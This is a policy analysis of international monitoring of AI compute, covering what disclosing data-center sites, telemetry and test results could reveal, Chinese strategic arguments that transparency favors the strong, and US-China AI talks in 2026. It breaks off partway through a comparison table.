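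Revealing a developer's backup capacity could discourage an attack or encourage one, depending on what the developer has. An attack looks less worthwhile if a rival learns that the developer keeps copies of its work elsewhere and has spare chips to continue it, and more worthwhile if the rival learns that it has neither. States with good backups might therefore want to advertise them, but a rival might then take other states' silence as a sign of weakness.

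How much a complete list of sites helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a state could continue an AI project at any one of ten sites, and its rival has an independent 90% chance of knowing about each. On average, the rival knows about nine. If it only wants to cause damage, learning the tenth hardly helps. But to stop the project, it has to know about all ten, and the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An honest, complete declaration would raise this to 100%.

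If the rival had a 99% chance of knowing about each site, it would already have about a 90% chance of knowing them all, and the declaration would add much less. But even a rival that had found all ten couldn't be certain there was no eleventh, and a list it trusted would remove that doubt.

A monitor has good reason to want a complete list, since a list with gaps can't rule out a secret project. The addresses that would reassure it most are the ones it didn't already have, but disclosing them also exposes the state most. So the visibility of the largest data centers is a weaker argument for a full registry than it first appears. It is a good argument for declaring the large sites and negotiating separately about the rest, although declaring the large sites would do little to reassure a rival worried about hidden ones.

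### Does obscurity buy time?

Security specialists generally distrust protection that depends on an adversary not knowing how something works or where it is. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the equipment, as long as the key stayed secret. A company can replace a leaked key, but it can't move a billion-dollar data center after the address leaks. If it had relied on keeping the address secret, it might also have put off protecting the building in other ways.

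The argument for obscurity is that even temporary secrecy can help. A rival that learns of a training run a year later can no longer interrupt it. An attacker in a war may have little time to look for targets and few weapons to use on uncertain ones. A terrorist group probably has worse information than a government, so it would benefit more from an official list. A secret that eventually leaks may still give a developer time to finish the defenses that Kerckhoffs' principle would require.

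Some data centers can stay hidden longer than others. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and analysts can often spot the cleared land at the beginning, so these sites may be noticed before the first chip arrives. A small site in an ordinary commercial building might go unnoticed for years, and the identity of a customer renting part of a large site might stay unknown for just as long.

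Secrecy also has drawbacks for residents, who use permit records to find out about air pollution and have good reason to ask how much power and water a data center will take. Brookings notes that data centers are already controversial in many communities and that some American counties have stopped approving new ones. Withholding the records would probably increase that opposition, and a rival government could still look at the satellite images.

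On balance, it is worth keeping schedules, users and backup arrangements secret, which a developer can change if they leak. Secrecy does little to protect the location of a very large building, and locations are getting harder to hide as data centers grow. Epoch estimates that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. But better algorithms could allow smaller, less conspicuous sites to do dangerous work.

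## What could disclosure reveal about how models are built?

An agreement to monitor AI facilities could also expose the methods developers use inside them, and methods are much easier to steal than hardware. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI laboratories, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. IAPS notes that people can memorize ideas and pass them on by word of mouth, whereas model weights are far too large for that. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

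Copying a method leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. If a rival's next model is suddenly much better, its developers can say they had the same idea, and they may be telling the truth. The loss is also permanent, because a state can expel inspectors or reschedule a training run but can't make a rival forget what it has learned. The rival may also benefit quickly, since a developer can use a better algorithm in its next training run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out.

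A valuable secret about how to build models can be small. Developers used to follow advice that led them to spend most of any additional compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind found that developers should instead increase the size of the model and the amount of training data in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 this change alone let developers get the same performance from a little over a quarter of the compute. DeepMind published the finding, but if it hadn't, an inspector could have worked it out from the model size and the amount of data for a few of its training runs.

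### What each kind of data could give away

An inspector checking a limit on training runs would not need to ask for algorithms. Daley expects a monitor to request details of chips, network traffic and workloads, and an agreement might also call for power readings and test results.

| Data | Why a monitor would want it | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and connections | To work out the largest possible training run | How much the developer could expand, and where its bottlenecks are |
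| Utilization (the share of the chips' capacity in use) | To estimate how much computation took place | How well the engineers keep the chips busy, and how often equipment fails |
| Network traffic | To see which chips are working together | How the developer divides a model among its chips |
| Power use | To check the other figures independently | When runs start, stop and restart |
| Workload records | To confirm what ran | Model size, amount of data, stages of training and failed experiments |
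| Test results | To check that a model is below an agreed level | How fast the developer is improving, and where its models are weak |

Workload records are probably the most sensitive for a developer, because they come closest to describing its methods. Records of breakdowns may matter more to a government. Daley notes that outages and chip availability could show how reliable a country's whole computing base is.

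Test results can be useful without exposing the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside institute tested a Google model while both the model's weights and the test questions stayed confidential. But a score shows how good a model is, which can be informative when combined with other data.

### Putting the pieces together

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilization. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The developer also reports the model's score on an agreed test. If a rival would need 10^27 operations to get that score, it can infer that the developer's methods are about three times as efficient as its own.

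These invented reports don't describe any technique, but the rival now knows that there is something worth finding and roughly how much it is worth. If the previous model showed no such advantage, the rival also knows about when the developer made the discovery, and can look at whom the developer hired and what its staff stopped publishing around that time. The rival still can't tell whether the improvement came from a better algorithm or better data.

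Knowing that an advance is possible can make it much easier for competitors to reproduce. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the details of its training. DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 estimate that reasoning models were as big an improvement on some tests as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models. OpenAI's announcement gave every competitor a reason to try the same approach, though research DeepSeek had already begun may also have helped it catch up quickly.

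Storing meter readings makes it harder to limit what others can infer from them. A meter that takes two readings a second produces about 63 million a year. An analyst today might use them only to check when training took place, but a better system could later search the same archive for failed runs or changes in the developer's training methods. The inspected state can't know when it signs an agreement how much later analysis will reveal, so a cautious government will probably assume the worst.

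### What researchers have learned from power and emissions

Recent experiments tested how much an outsider can learn from a chip's physical behavior. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software distinguished training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, made a similar distinction using counters that chips already report, with a dataset of 93 training, 40 inference and 19 other workloads.

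A monitor is more likely to be able to meter a whole building than to probe every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated readings from such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. From five minutes of readings, their software detected at least 96% of the training runs that an operator had not tried to disguise, with false alarms in 1% of cases without training. They had no measurements from a real data center, and other computing work with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

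The rhythm also contains clues about the developer's methods, because it varies with the size of the model, the amount of data processed in each step, how the developer divides the work among chips, and the hardware. Many combinations of these could produce the same rhythm, so a rival would find it hard to infer the methods from one reading. Also having the chip inventory and a description of the network would make this easier.

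A power meter alone wouldn't be enough to check a limit on the size of training runs. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers found that power readings only roughly indicate how much computation took place. So a monitor would have reason to ask for more revealing data as well.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used electromagnetic emissions from five consumer graphics chips to reconstruct the architecture of the models running on them (the arrangement and size of their layers). They identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated their settings with 94.0% accuracy, but did not recover weights or training data. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, found similar details of publicly available models from power and heat readings. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite work that reconstructed users' text from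 traces of which parts of a model were active, so careless monitoring could also expose customers' text.

None of these experiments recovered the design of a frontier model spread across thousands of chips. A reading for a whole building would mix the signals from all those chips and probably hide most of this detail. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that their software worked nearly as well when they reduced the number of readings per second by a factor of 256, so a monitor might be able to recognize training from much less data. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test whether collecting less data would also hide a model's architecture.

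### How much is a method worth?

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from those years on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared older and newer designs at several sizes and found that some innovations help much more as compute grows. Extrapolating to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Switching from an older design to the Transformer contributed a 352-fold gain, and the new balance between model size and data contributed a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes produce a gain of about 1,300 times, which is 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

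If this is right, most secrets are worth little, but a few are extremely valuable. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, so a rival that learned the number of layers in an ordinary Transformer would gain very little. It would gain far more from learning about a new design as important as the Transformer, and a monitor might notice such a design because the chips running it behaved in an unfamiliar way.

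The results also suggest that a rival needs a lot of compute to get the full benefit of a stolen method. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments used tiny models, and that the estimates for 2023 extend the trend across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason for caution. Developers may have found methods that favor large runs because they expected to keep getting more compute. Under a long-term limit, they might look for methods that work better in small runs, so a treaty that limited compute could make algorithmic secrets useful to more countries.

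Estimates of the overall rate of progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year, while the compute used for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly rate for matching a capability that someone has already reached. A critic replied that this result depended on a few models whose developers had used compute very inefficiently.

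Much of this progress may come from better data. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, data could explain more of it than better algorithms do. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A detailed workload record might reveal how a developer chose its training examples, which a power meter can't show.

### Would the ideas spread anyway?

Methods for building models already spread in other ways. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk to friends at other companies. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and intelligence services steal what they can. If rivals will soon learn a method anyway, revealing it through monitoring does little extra damage.

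Competitors catch up quickly. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The gap used to be longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, open models took until July 2024 to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from early 2023. They matched GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, by December 2024.

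Some of these competitors have far less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. These competitors are probably getting good methods from others or discovering their own.

But the time it takes competitors to match a model is a poor measure of how fast a particular secret spreads. A competitor can copy some of a better model's results without learning the method by training its own model on the better one's answers, a technique called distillation. That time is also measured from the model's release, when its developer may already have been using the method for months.

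Even a lead of only four months matters. If methods improve tenfold a year, four months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10^(4/12), or about 2.2. A developer that lost all its unpublished methods today, instead of gradually over the next four months, would lose an advantage roughly equal to doubling its compute. With Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year, the factor would be between 1.3 and 3.7. It could become much larger if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up.

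The argument that ideas spread anyway is strongest for methods that hundreds of employees know or that outsiders can guess from a released product. It is weaker for failed experiments, which developers rarely publish, though knowing about them could save a rival months of work. It hardly applies to classified government projects, where few people know the methods and nobody sells the result. It also doesn't cover schedules or equipment failures, which would not appear in a research paper. Official records could also confirm rumors that a rival would otherwise hesitate to act on.

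The argument also depends on laboratories remaining easy to steal from. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were between the second and third of five security levels, where the fifth would protect them from a determined attack by a major state. A capable intelligence service might therefore have learned little from a monitor that it couldn't have learned through theft. RAND considers methods harder to protect than weights but calls the problem "not intractable", and says many developers may already be taking the simpler precautions. As laboratories prevent other leaks, information from monitoring will make up a larger share of what a rival can learn.

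Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes that developers of moderately risky models disclose their safety tests while the state enforces secrecy for weights and new algorithms. Developers would not disclose the algorithms directly, but a rival could still look for clues about them by comparing the test results with estimates of compute.

### From copying to sabotage

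Thiergart warns that stolen algorithmic secrets could also help a rival plan sabotage, because the rival would know more about how the developer works. Covert sabotage might reduce a model's performance only gradually and be very hard to detect. In a related experiment, Chaudhuri and colleagues used what they had learned about models' architecture to design inputs that misled those models more than 93% of the time on average. This supports Thiergart's warning only indirectly, because misleading a finished model is very different from damaging a training run.

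The possibility of sabotage weakens the argument that a secret loses its value once competitors have caught up. A rival could use its knowledge of a method to sabotage a developer that still relied on it, even if the method were no longer new and the rival didn't have enough chips to use it.

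## Why do Chinese strategists say transparency favors the strong?

Two countries can disclose the same things about their weapons, and one may lose much more security than the other. Chinese military writers have argued this for at least two decades, mostly about conventional forces and nuclear weapons. They say that a strong state deters its enemies by revealing its forces, while a weak state shows its enemies what to attack. British ministers privately had a similar fear in the early 1930s, but Chinese writers use it to argue publicly for letting each country decide how much to disclose.

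### The argument in Chinese texts

Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, quotes several of the main texts, including *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative book that Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi edited in 2005. Peng and Yao accept that a country may publicize its strategy and strength, as long as this suits its circumstances and reveals no military secrets. They also list parades, joint exercises and military visits as ways to deter an enemy by showing strength.

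In 2007 Luo Yuan, a major general at the Academy of Military Sciences, said that how much a country discloses must depend on the international situation. In 2009 Lu Yin, a researcher at the Chinese military's National Defense University, said that "transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence," and that strong countries use transparency to pressure or even bully weak ones.

Teng (2012) argues in *Strategic Transparency*, an essay for the state-run magazine Beijing Review, that disclosure shows a rival how much damage a state could do but also helps the rival plan an attack. A rival facing far more weapons than it could destroy has good reason to be afraid and can do little with the information. But if the state has only a few weapons, the rival learns that there is not much to fear, and perhaps where the weapons are. Teng concludes that a weaker country is likely to become suspicious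 when a powerful one demands openness.

Teng retells a story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* to show how hiding weakness can help. Zhuge Liang, a prime minister facing a much stronger army, convinces it that an empty fortress is full of ambushes, a bluff that an inspection would have exposed.

The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro studied more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources and found four strands of thinking:

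- The United States is inherently dangerous because it is a declining dominant power.
- Transparency makes war more likely while power is shifting from one country to another.
- Transparency gives an opponent operational advantages.
- Only strong states can use transparency to strengthen deterrence.

The claim about shifting power agrees with Powell's finding that full information doesn't always prevent war.

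Mastro considers the sources consistent with a "vulnerability hypothesis", in which rising powers resist transparency because it would endanger them. The sources are good evidence of what Chinese strategists argue but weaker evidence that the argument drives policy, because a government that wanted secrecy for other reasons could publish the same arguments.

### Intentions first, and trust before transparency

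Chinese writers generally deny that their country is secretive about what matters most. Teng argues that a state's intentions matter more than its weapons, and that China has made its intentions clear by pursuing a defensive policy. After its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Teng thinks that, given this promise, the number and location of China's nuclear weapons matter little.

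Two Chinese scholars, Zhu and Bo, made a more careful version of this argument in their work for a project that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes in *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003). They distinguished a state's defense doctrine from technical information about its forces, and thought that misunderstandings about intentions were the greater danger. They thought that weak states need to be ambiguous about their forces because a stronger rival could exploit the details, but that a state should not lie about its intentions because this would ruin its reputation.

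A rival can't easily check a promise, though, and a government can break one much faster than it can build an arsenal. Teng's essay also gives rivals some reason for doubt, since it cites Sun Tzu's maxim that all warfare is based on deception. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggested that states could test each other's intentions through access to military academies, political conferences and policymakers. Visitors could see whether officers think and behave in line with official statements. They wouldn't learn where the missiles are, but they might miss a secret decision by a few leaders.

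Zhou (2013), in *Understanding China's Military Transparency*, adds that trust has to come before transparency, because people don't confess to a listener who may be an enemy. Zhou, an honorary fellow at the Academy of Military Science, wants Western countries to begin by convincing China that they mean no harm. But governments usually negotiate inspections because they distrust each other, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other when they signed SALT I.

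Zhou has a better explanation for the Cold War agreements. Each superpower had more warheads than it needed, so both could give some up without upsetting the balance between them. China had no such balance with the United States. This explanation again depends on relative strength and has little to do with trust.

### How hidden missiles deter an attack

The argument is most precise for nuclear weapons. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, begins by asking what deterred the United States. It had far better nuclear forces than China, and an analyst using Cold War methods would have concluded that China could not retaliate after an American first strike.

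Wu's answer is first-strike uncertainty, defined as the probability that the victim of a first strike will retaliate. An attacker hesitates because it doubts that it can destroy everything it must. A state can raise the probability of retaliation by keeping its missiles moving, putting them underground or behind mountains, and above all hiding them. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher.

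An example with invented numbers shows why disclosure harms a small nuclear force much more than a large one. Suppose that an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each hidden missile and a 99% chance of destroying any missile it finds, and that its success against one missile doesn't affect its chances against another.

| Size of force | Chance that at least one missile survives if locations are hidden | Chance if the state declares every location |
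|---|---|---|
| 20 missiles | 90% | 18% |
| 300 missiles | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 1,000 missiles | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A state with 1,000 missiles can publish a map of them and still expect about ten to survive an attack, but a state with 20 would lose most of its ability to retaliate if it did the same. Washington and Moscow could therefore exchange the coordinates of their nuclear forces under START I and still be able to retaliate. Wu writes that, from the Chinese perspective, revealing where the silos are would weaken both deterrence and stability.

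It is much harder to say how much uncertainty a state needs. Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, joked that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95%. By that standard, even the 18% in the example might deter an attack. Wu thinks some scholars have been too optimistic and that slight uncertainty may not be enough. Wu doesn't give a figure but argues from history that China's adversaries took its deterrent seriously once China could deliver its weapons and had made some of them hard to find.

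China's mobile missiles were never easy to hide. In peacetime, China usually kept them in garrisons or underground, where a surprise attack could destroy or trap them. A unit with DF-21 missiles needed six service trucks, which made it easier to spot, and could launch only from sites it had surveyed in advance.

### The official position in 2025

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. In a short passage on nuclear transparency, the government says that transparency should build mutual trust and take account of each country's security environment and interests, and that each country should carry it out voluntarily, according to its own conditions. It adds that, at present, transparency "in intentions and policies is of the most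 practical significance," and presents China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical measure of this kind.

If each country decides for itself what its conditions allow, a country that feels weak can always decline to disclose its forces. The government doesn't, however, repeat in this passage that transparency favors the strong.

The white paper also lists China's agreement with Russia to notify each other of missile launches, and the warning China gave other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A warning like this prevents a dangerous misunderstanding without revealing where China keeps its missiles, and it also demonstrates that the missile works.

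Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, is sympathetic and thinks nobody should have expected details about the arsenal. Rust suggests that if China gave up its long-standing secrecy, that could even mean it was moving away from a defensive nuclear posture. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, is more critical, noting that the government avoids Western demands for openness about a rapidly growing arsenal. Mokry expects China to keep offering limited measures to reduce risks while keeping its forces' capabilities strictly secret.

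### Has a stronger China disclosed more?

If transparency helps the strong, a country should want more of it as its power grows. Kardon thought in 2010 that this was already happening in China. China had displayed 52 new weapon systems at a parade in 2009 and publicized a missile-defense test in January 2010. That July, a newspaper editorial argued that open naval exercises strengthened deterrence. Chinese writers also began to argue that citizens had a right to know how the military spent their money, which could help justify the military's budget.

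Kardon described much of this as pageantry. A parade shows that a weapon exists but not that its crew can use it in a war, and a realistic exercise might go wrong in public. Kardon still expected China to become more transparent as its forces improved. Zhou similarly predicted in 2013 that China would become more open as it grew more confident in its own strength and in other countries' good intentions. Zhou wrote that China had by then opened almost all its types of equipment to foreign military visitors, except its aircraft carrier and nuclear submarines.

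China's conduct since then fits the prediction about display better than the one about disclosure. Its 2024 missile launch was public and impressive. But it published white papers on national defense less often as it became far stronger. It had published six by January 2009, one every two years, and only four more in the almost 17 years that followed, based on the total of ten given in the 2025 white paper.

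China's nuclear arsenal was growing too. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (Kaufman and Waidelich, 2023) reports that the US Department of Defense estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 warheads and might double that number by 2030. A year later, the department predicted at least 1,000 by 2030. In the invented example, a force of several hundred missiles could survive the disclosure of its locations quite well, but China has not disclosed the locations of its own missiles.

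Chinese strategists may still feel weak. Kaufman and Waidelich reviewed about four dozen Chinese publications, mostly from 2017 to 2022. Many of the writers worried that American missile defenses, precise conventional weapons, and cyber and space capabilities could leave China unable to retaliate. Because strength is relative, a country can build many more missiles without becoming more confident that enough would survive an attack and reach their targets.

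Wu has since become more hopeful. According to Rust, Wu argued in *International Security* in 2025 that China might soon be confident enough in its arsenal to accept nuclear risk-reduction measures it once considered harmful to its security. Such a change would be a useful test of the theory. At the moment, supporters can attribute openness to China feeling strong and secrecy to it still feeling weak, so almost anything China does seems to confirm the theory.

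### Does secrecy make rivals assume the worst?

Secrecy may protect a weak state from attack but frighten its neighbors into arming. *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency* (Kiselycznyk and Saunders, 2010) describes this as part of the security dilemma, in which a country that tries to make itself safer leaves others feeling less safe. If those countries know little about its forces, they may overestimate the threat and build up their own.

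Wu gives the unusual reply that overestimating an opponent can help keep the peace. Each side knows the weaknesses of its own forces but tends to overestimate how well the other could retaliate, so both are cautious. This is persuasive for weapons that a state would use only after an attack. But if a rival overestimates a state's ability to attack first, or thinks the state is about to gain a decisive advantage, the rival has a reason to strike sooner. This happens in Arnold's imagined case, where American officials misread a stockpile of chips.

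The Union of Concerned Scientists thought ambiguity might be an asset for China in its contest with the United States but a serious liability in its relations with other Asian countries. A country with no plans to attack China could still respond to the uncertainty by buying more weapons.

A state can also use this argument to excuse a buildup, because secrecy conceals growth as well as weakness. It can keep calling itself weak as long as any other state is stronger. Zhou acknowledged in 2013 that the West thought China was strong enough to be safe from attack. He replied that China still lagged behind Western powers, might have to fight over Taiwan or disputed waters, and would not finish modernizing its forces until mid-century.

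Assurances about intentions don't solve this problem. In 2012 Teng wrote that China was concentrating on its economy and would not spend heavily on enlarging its nuclear arsenal. Nine years later the Pentagon forecast that China would have 1,000 warheads. Teng was describing policy "at present" and may have been right about it, but a neighbor that relied on the statement would have planned for a much smaller force.

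Chinese authors reply that the United States forced the change. They argue, in the writings Kaufman and Waidelich studied, that the weaker state has to improve its forces if the stronger one undermines its ability to retaliate. Many of them had once thought a small arsenal was enough, and none of the publications proposed matching the American arsenal. The Chinese government insists in its 2025 white paper that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires. This may be sincere, but foreigners can't judge whether an arsenal is the minimum without knowing its size.

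### How China's white papers compare

Chinese officials have also said that their country is becoming more open and that others should not hold it to American standards. Kiselycznyk and Saunders tested this by giving defense white papers one of four ratings on each of 19 subjects, including doctrine, force structure, weapons and budgets. They compared China's six papers from 1998 to 2008 with one another, then compared the latest with papers from 13 other places in Asia and the Pacific.

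China's papers had become only modestly more transparent. They disclosed little about weapons and force structure throughout, and the 2008 paper left out the total number of military personnel, which all the earlier ones had included. It gave a defense budget but did not separate spending on research from spending on weapons purchases. Japan's paper gave the number and specifications of individual types of weapons and described what the country planned to buy.

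Overall, China was about as transparent as India and most Southeast Asian countries, and much less transparent than Japan and South Korea. So Chinese officials were right that China had become more open and that many countries were no more open than China. Kiselycznyk and Saunders answer that China's growing power makes Japan, South Korea, India and Australia a fairer comparison than its smaller neighbors.

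The scores also raise a problem for the theory that weakness is the main reason for secrecy. Indonesia, the Philippines and Taiwan are all weaker than China but were more transparent, and Taiwan has more reason than almost anyone to fear a Chinese attack. Most of the more transparent governments were democracies, whose voters and legislators expect to see military budgets. Alliances with the United States may also have made disclosure safer for Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, but Indonesia had no such alliance.

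This suggests that a country's political system influences how much it publishes, and that a weak state can reveal a good deal without inviting an attack. It doesn't disprove the argument, since white papers rarely include details useful for targeting, such as the coordinates of a missile base. The method may also have favored China. Australia scored poorly on some subjects because it publishes budget details elsewhere, while China had no comparable documents to leave out. The comparison is more than 15 years old, so it can't show how open China is today.

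### Do Chinese authors apply the argument to AI?

Little published Chinese work applies the argument to frontier AI. Chinese-language discussions of whether to disclose compute are hard to find, as are Chinese responses to MAIM, although some may well exist. Several scholars have written about related subjects, but they don't speak for the government, and what they leave out is not evidence of an official position.

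The closest statement is in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons and "other key strategic capabilities" are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be difficult to achieve in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust add to the difficulty. Sun doesn't say that AI data centers are among these capabilities. A government that did count them could apply the same reasoning, but Sun recommends cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as assessing the risks of losing control of advanced AI.

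In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University warns that AI could help the stronger side find and strike the other side's deterrent forces. If so, a weaker nuclear power has more reason to hide its missiles, even though hiding them becomes harder. Qi is still open to "limited two-way transparency", in which the two countries might one day share some information about how they test their AI systems and keep algorithms safe.

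Qi also describes what governments could tell each other when an AI malfunction might look like an attack. They would report when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how sure they were of the cause, whether someone might have faked the signs, and what they were doing to contain it. This would reveal very little about the rest of a government's AI program.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more concerned with who sets the rules. According to a summary of her views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from May 2026, she supports mutual exchanges about safety incidents and methods of testing models. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" reviews or compliance systems that the United States designed alone. This resembles Lu Yin's complaint that strong countries use transparency to put pressure on weak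 ones. But Cai objects to one-sided terms, and a reciprocal inspection might meet her objection while still exposing the weaker side more.

Other Chinese scholars doubt that nuclear arms control is a good model for AI. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Overcoming the trap of the nuclear analogy"), argue that nuclear technology came from secretive laboratories, while AI depends heavily on open-source software and spreads through countless applications. They describe nuclear risk as a problem of unequal information, in which regulators know what the danger is but not where it is. With AI, they say, nobody knows in advance what the dangers will be. That would make AI harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, because inspectors would struggle to look for dangers that nobody has identified.

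Su and Jia also worry that nuclear-style controls on AI would slow innovation and widen the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. So a Chinese scholar can favor publishing AI models and still oppose strict international controls, and someone who defends secrecy about missiles doesn't necessarily want secrecy about algorithms.

### The talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have so far focused on subjects that require little disclosure. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI, two years after the only previous round. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the newsletter. Rivals can agree on that goal more easily than on monitoring each other's laboratories.

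Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to the United States, the governments announced the AI dialogue and incident channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November and mentioned no inspections or declarations of compute.

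Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and also agreed that humans should make the major decisions about military AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government explained how this would work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

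The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit, according to BigGo Finance. Washington could use an honest count of China's chips to judge how well those restrictions were working, so Beijing has a reason to withhold it even if nobody is planning an attack.

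## Do AI leaders and laggards want different things disclosed?

The United States leads China in frontier AI, but by much less in models than in hardware. Open-weight models, which include many of China's best, trailed the best closed models by about four months in early 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 18 times the working capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

A lead in models and a lead in chips are vulnerable to different disclosures. A rival could wipe out much of a four-month lead in models by learning a few good methods. It can't copy a million chips, but it can attack the buildings that house them. The leader (the state ahead) and the laggard (the state behind) therefore have reason to hide different things.

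### When it pays to reveal a secret

A weapon can deter only an enemy who knows about it, but some weapons stop working once the enemy finds out about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the advantage they had lost.

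Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability ask how hard it would be to replace and how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The United States had no substitute for it, and the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defense radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The United States could get similar intelligence from other sources, and changing the communications would have been expensive for the slow Soviet bureaucracy.

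A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, draws a more general distinction between the ability to do something and the equipment that does it. For example, a navy can convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance without releasing technical data.

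AI developers already do something similar when they publish test scores but keep their methods secret. But this protects an AI method less well than it protected stealth, because a rival can respond by building the same thing, as competitors did after OpenAI released o1. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of spreading technology in an exchange with Green and Long in *Correspondence*.

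The risk is smaller for some AI capabilities. A government whose model is very good at finding software flaws can show a rival a few of them. The rival will fix those, but the model can find more. Timing also matters, as Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* stresses for military technology. A leader gives away little by demonstrating an ability that its rivals are about to match, though the demonstration will also impress them less.

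### Does transparency favor the strong?

Chinese strategists say that it does. Whether they are right about AI depends on what the two states disclose.

| What a state would disclose about itself | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
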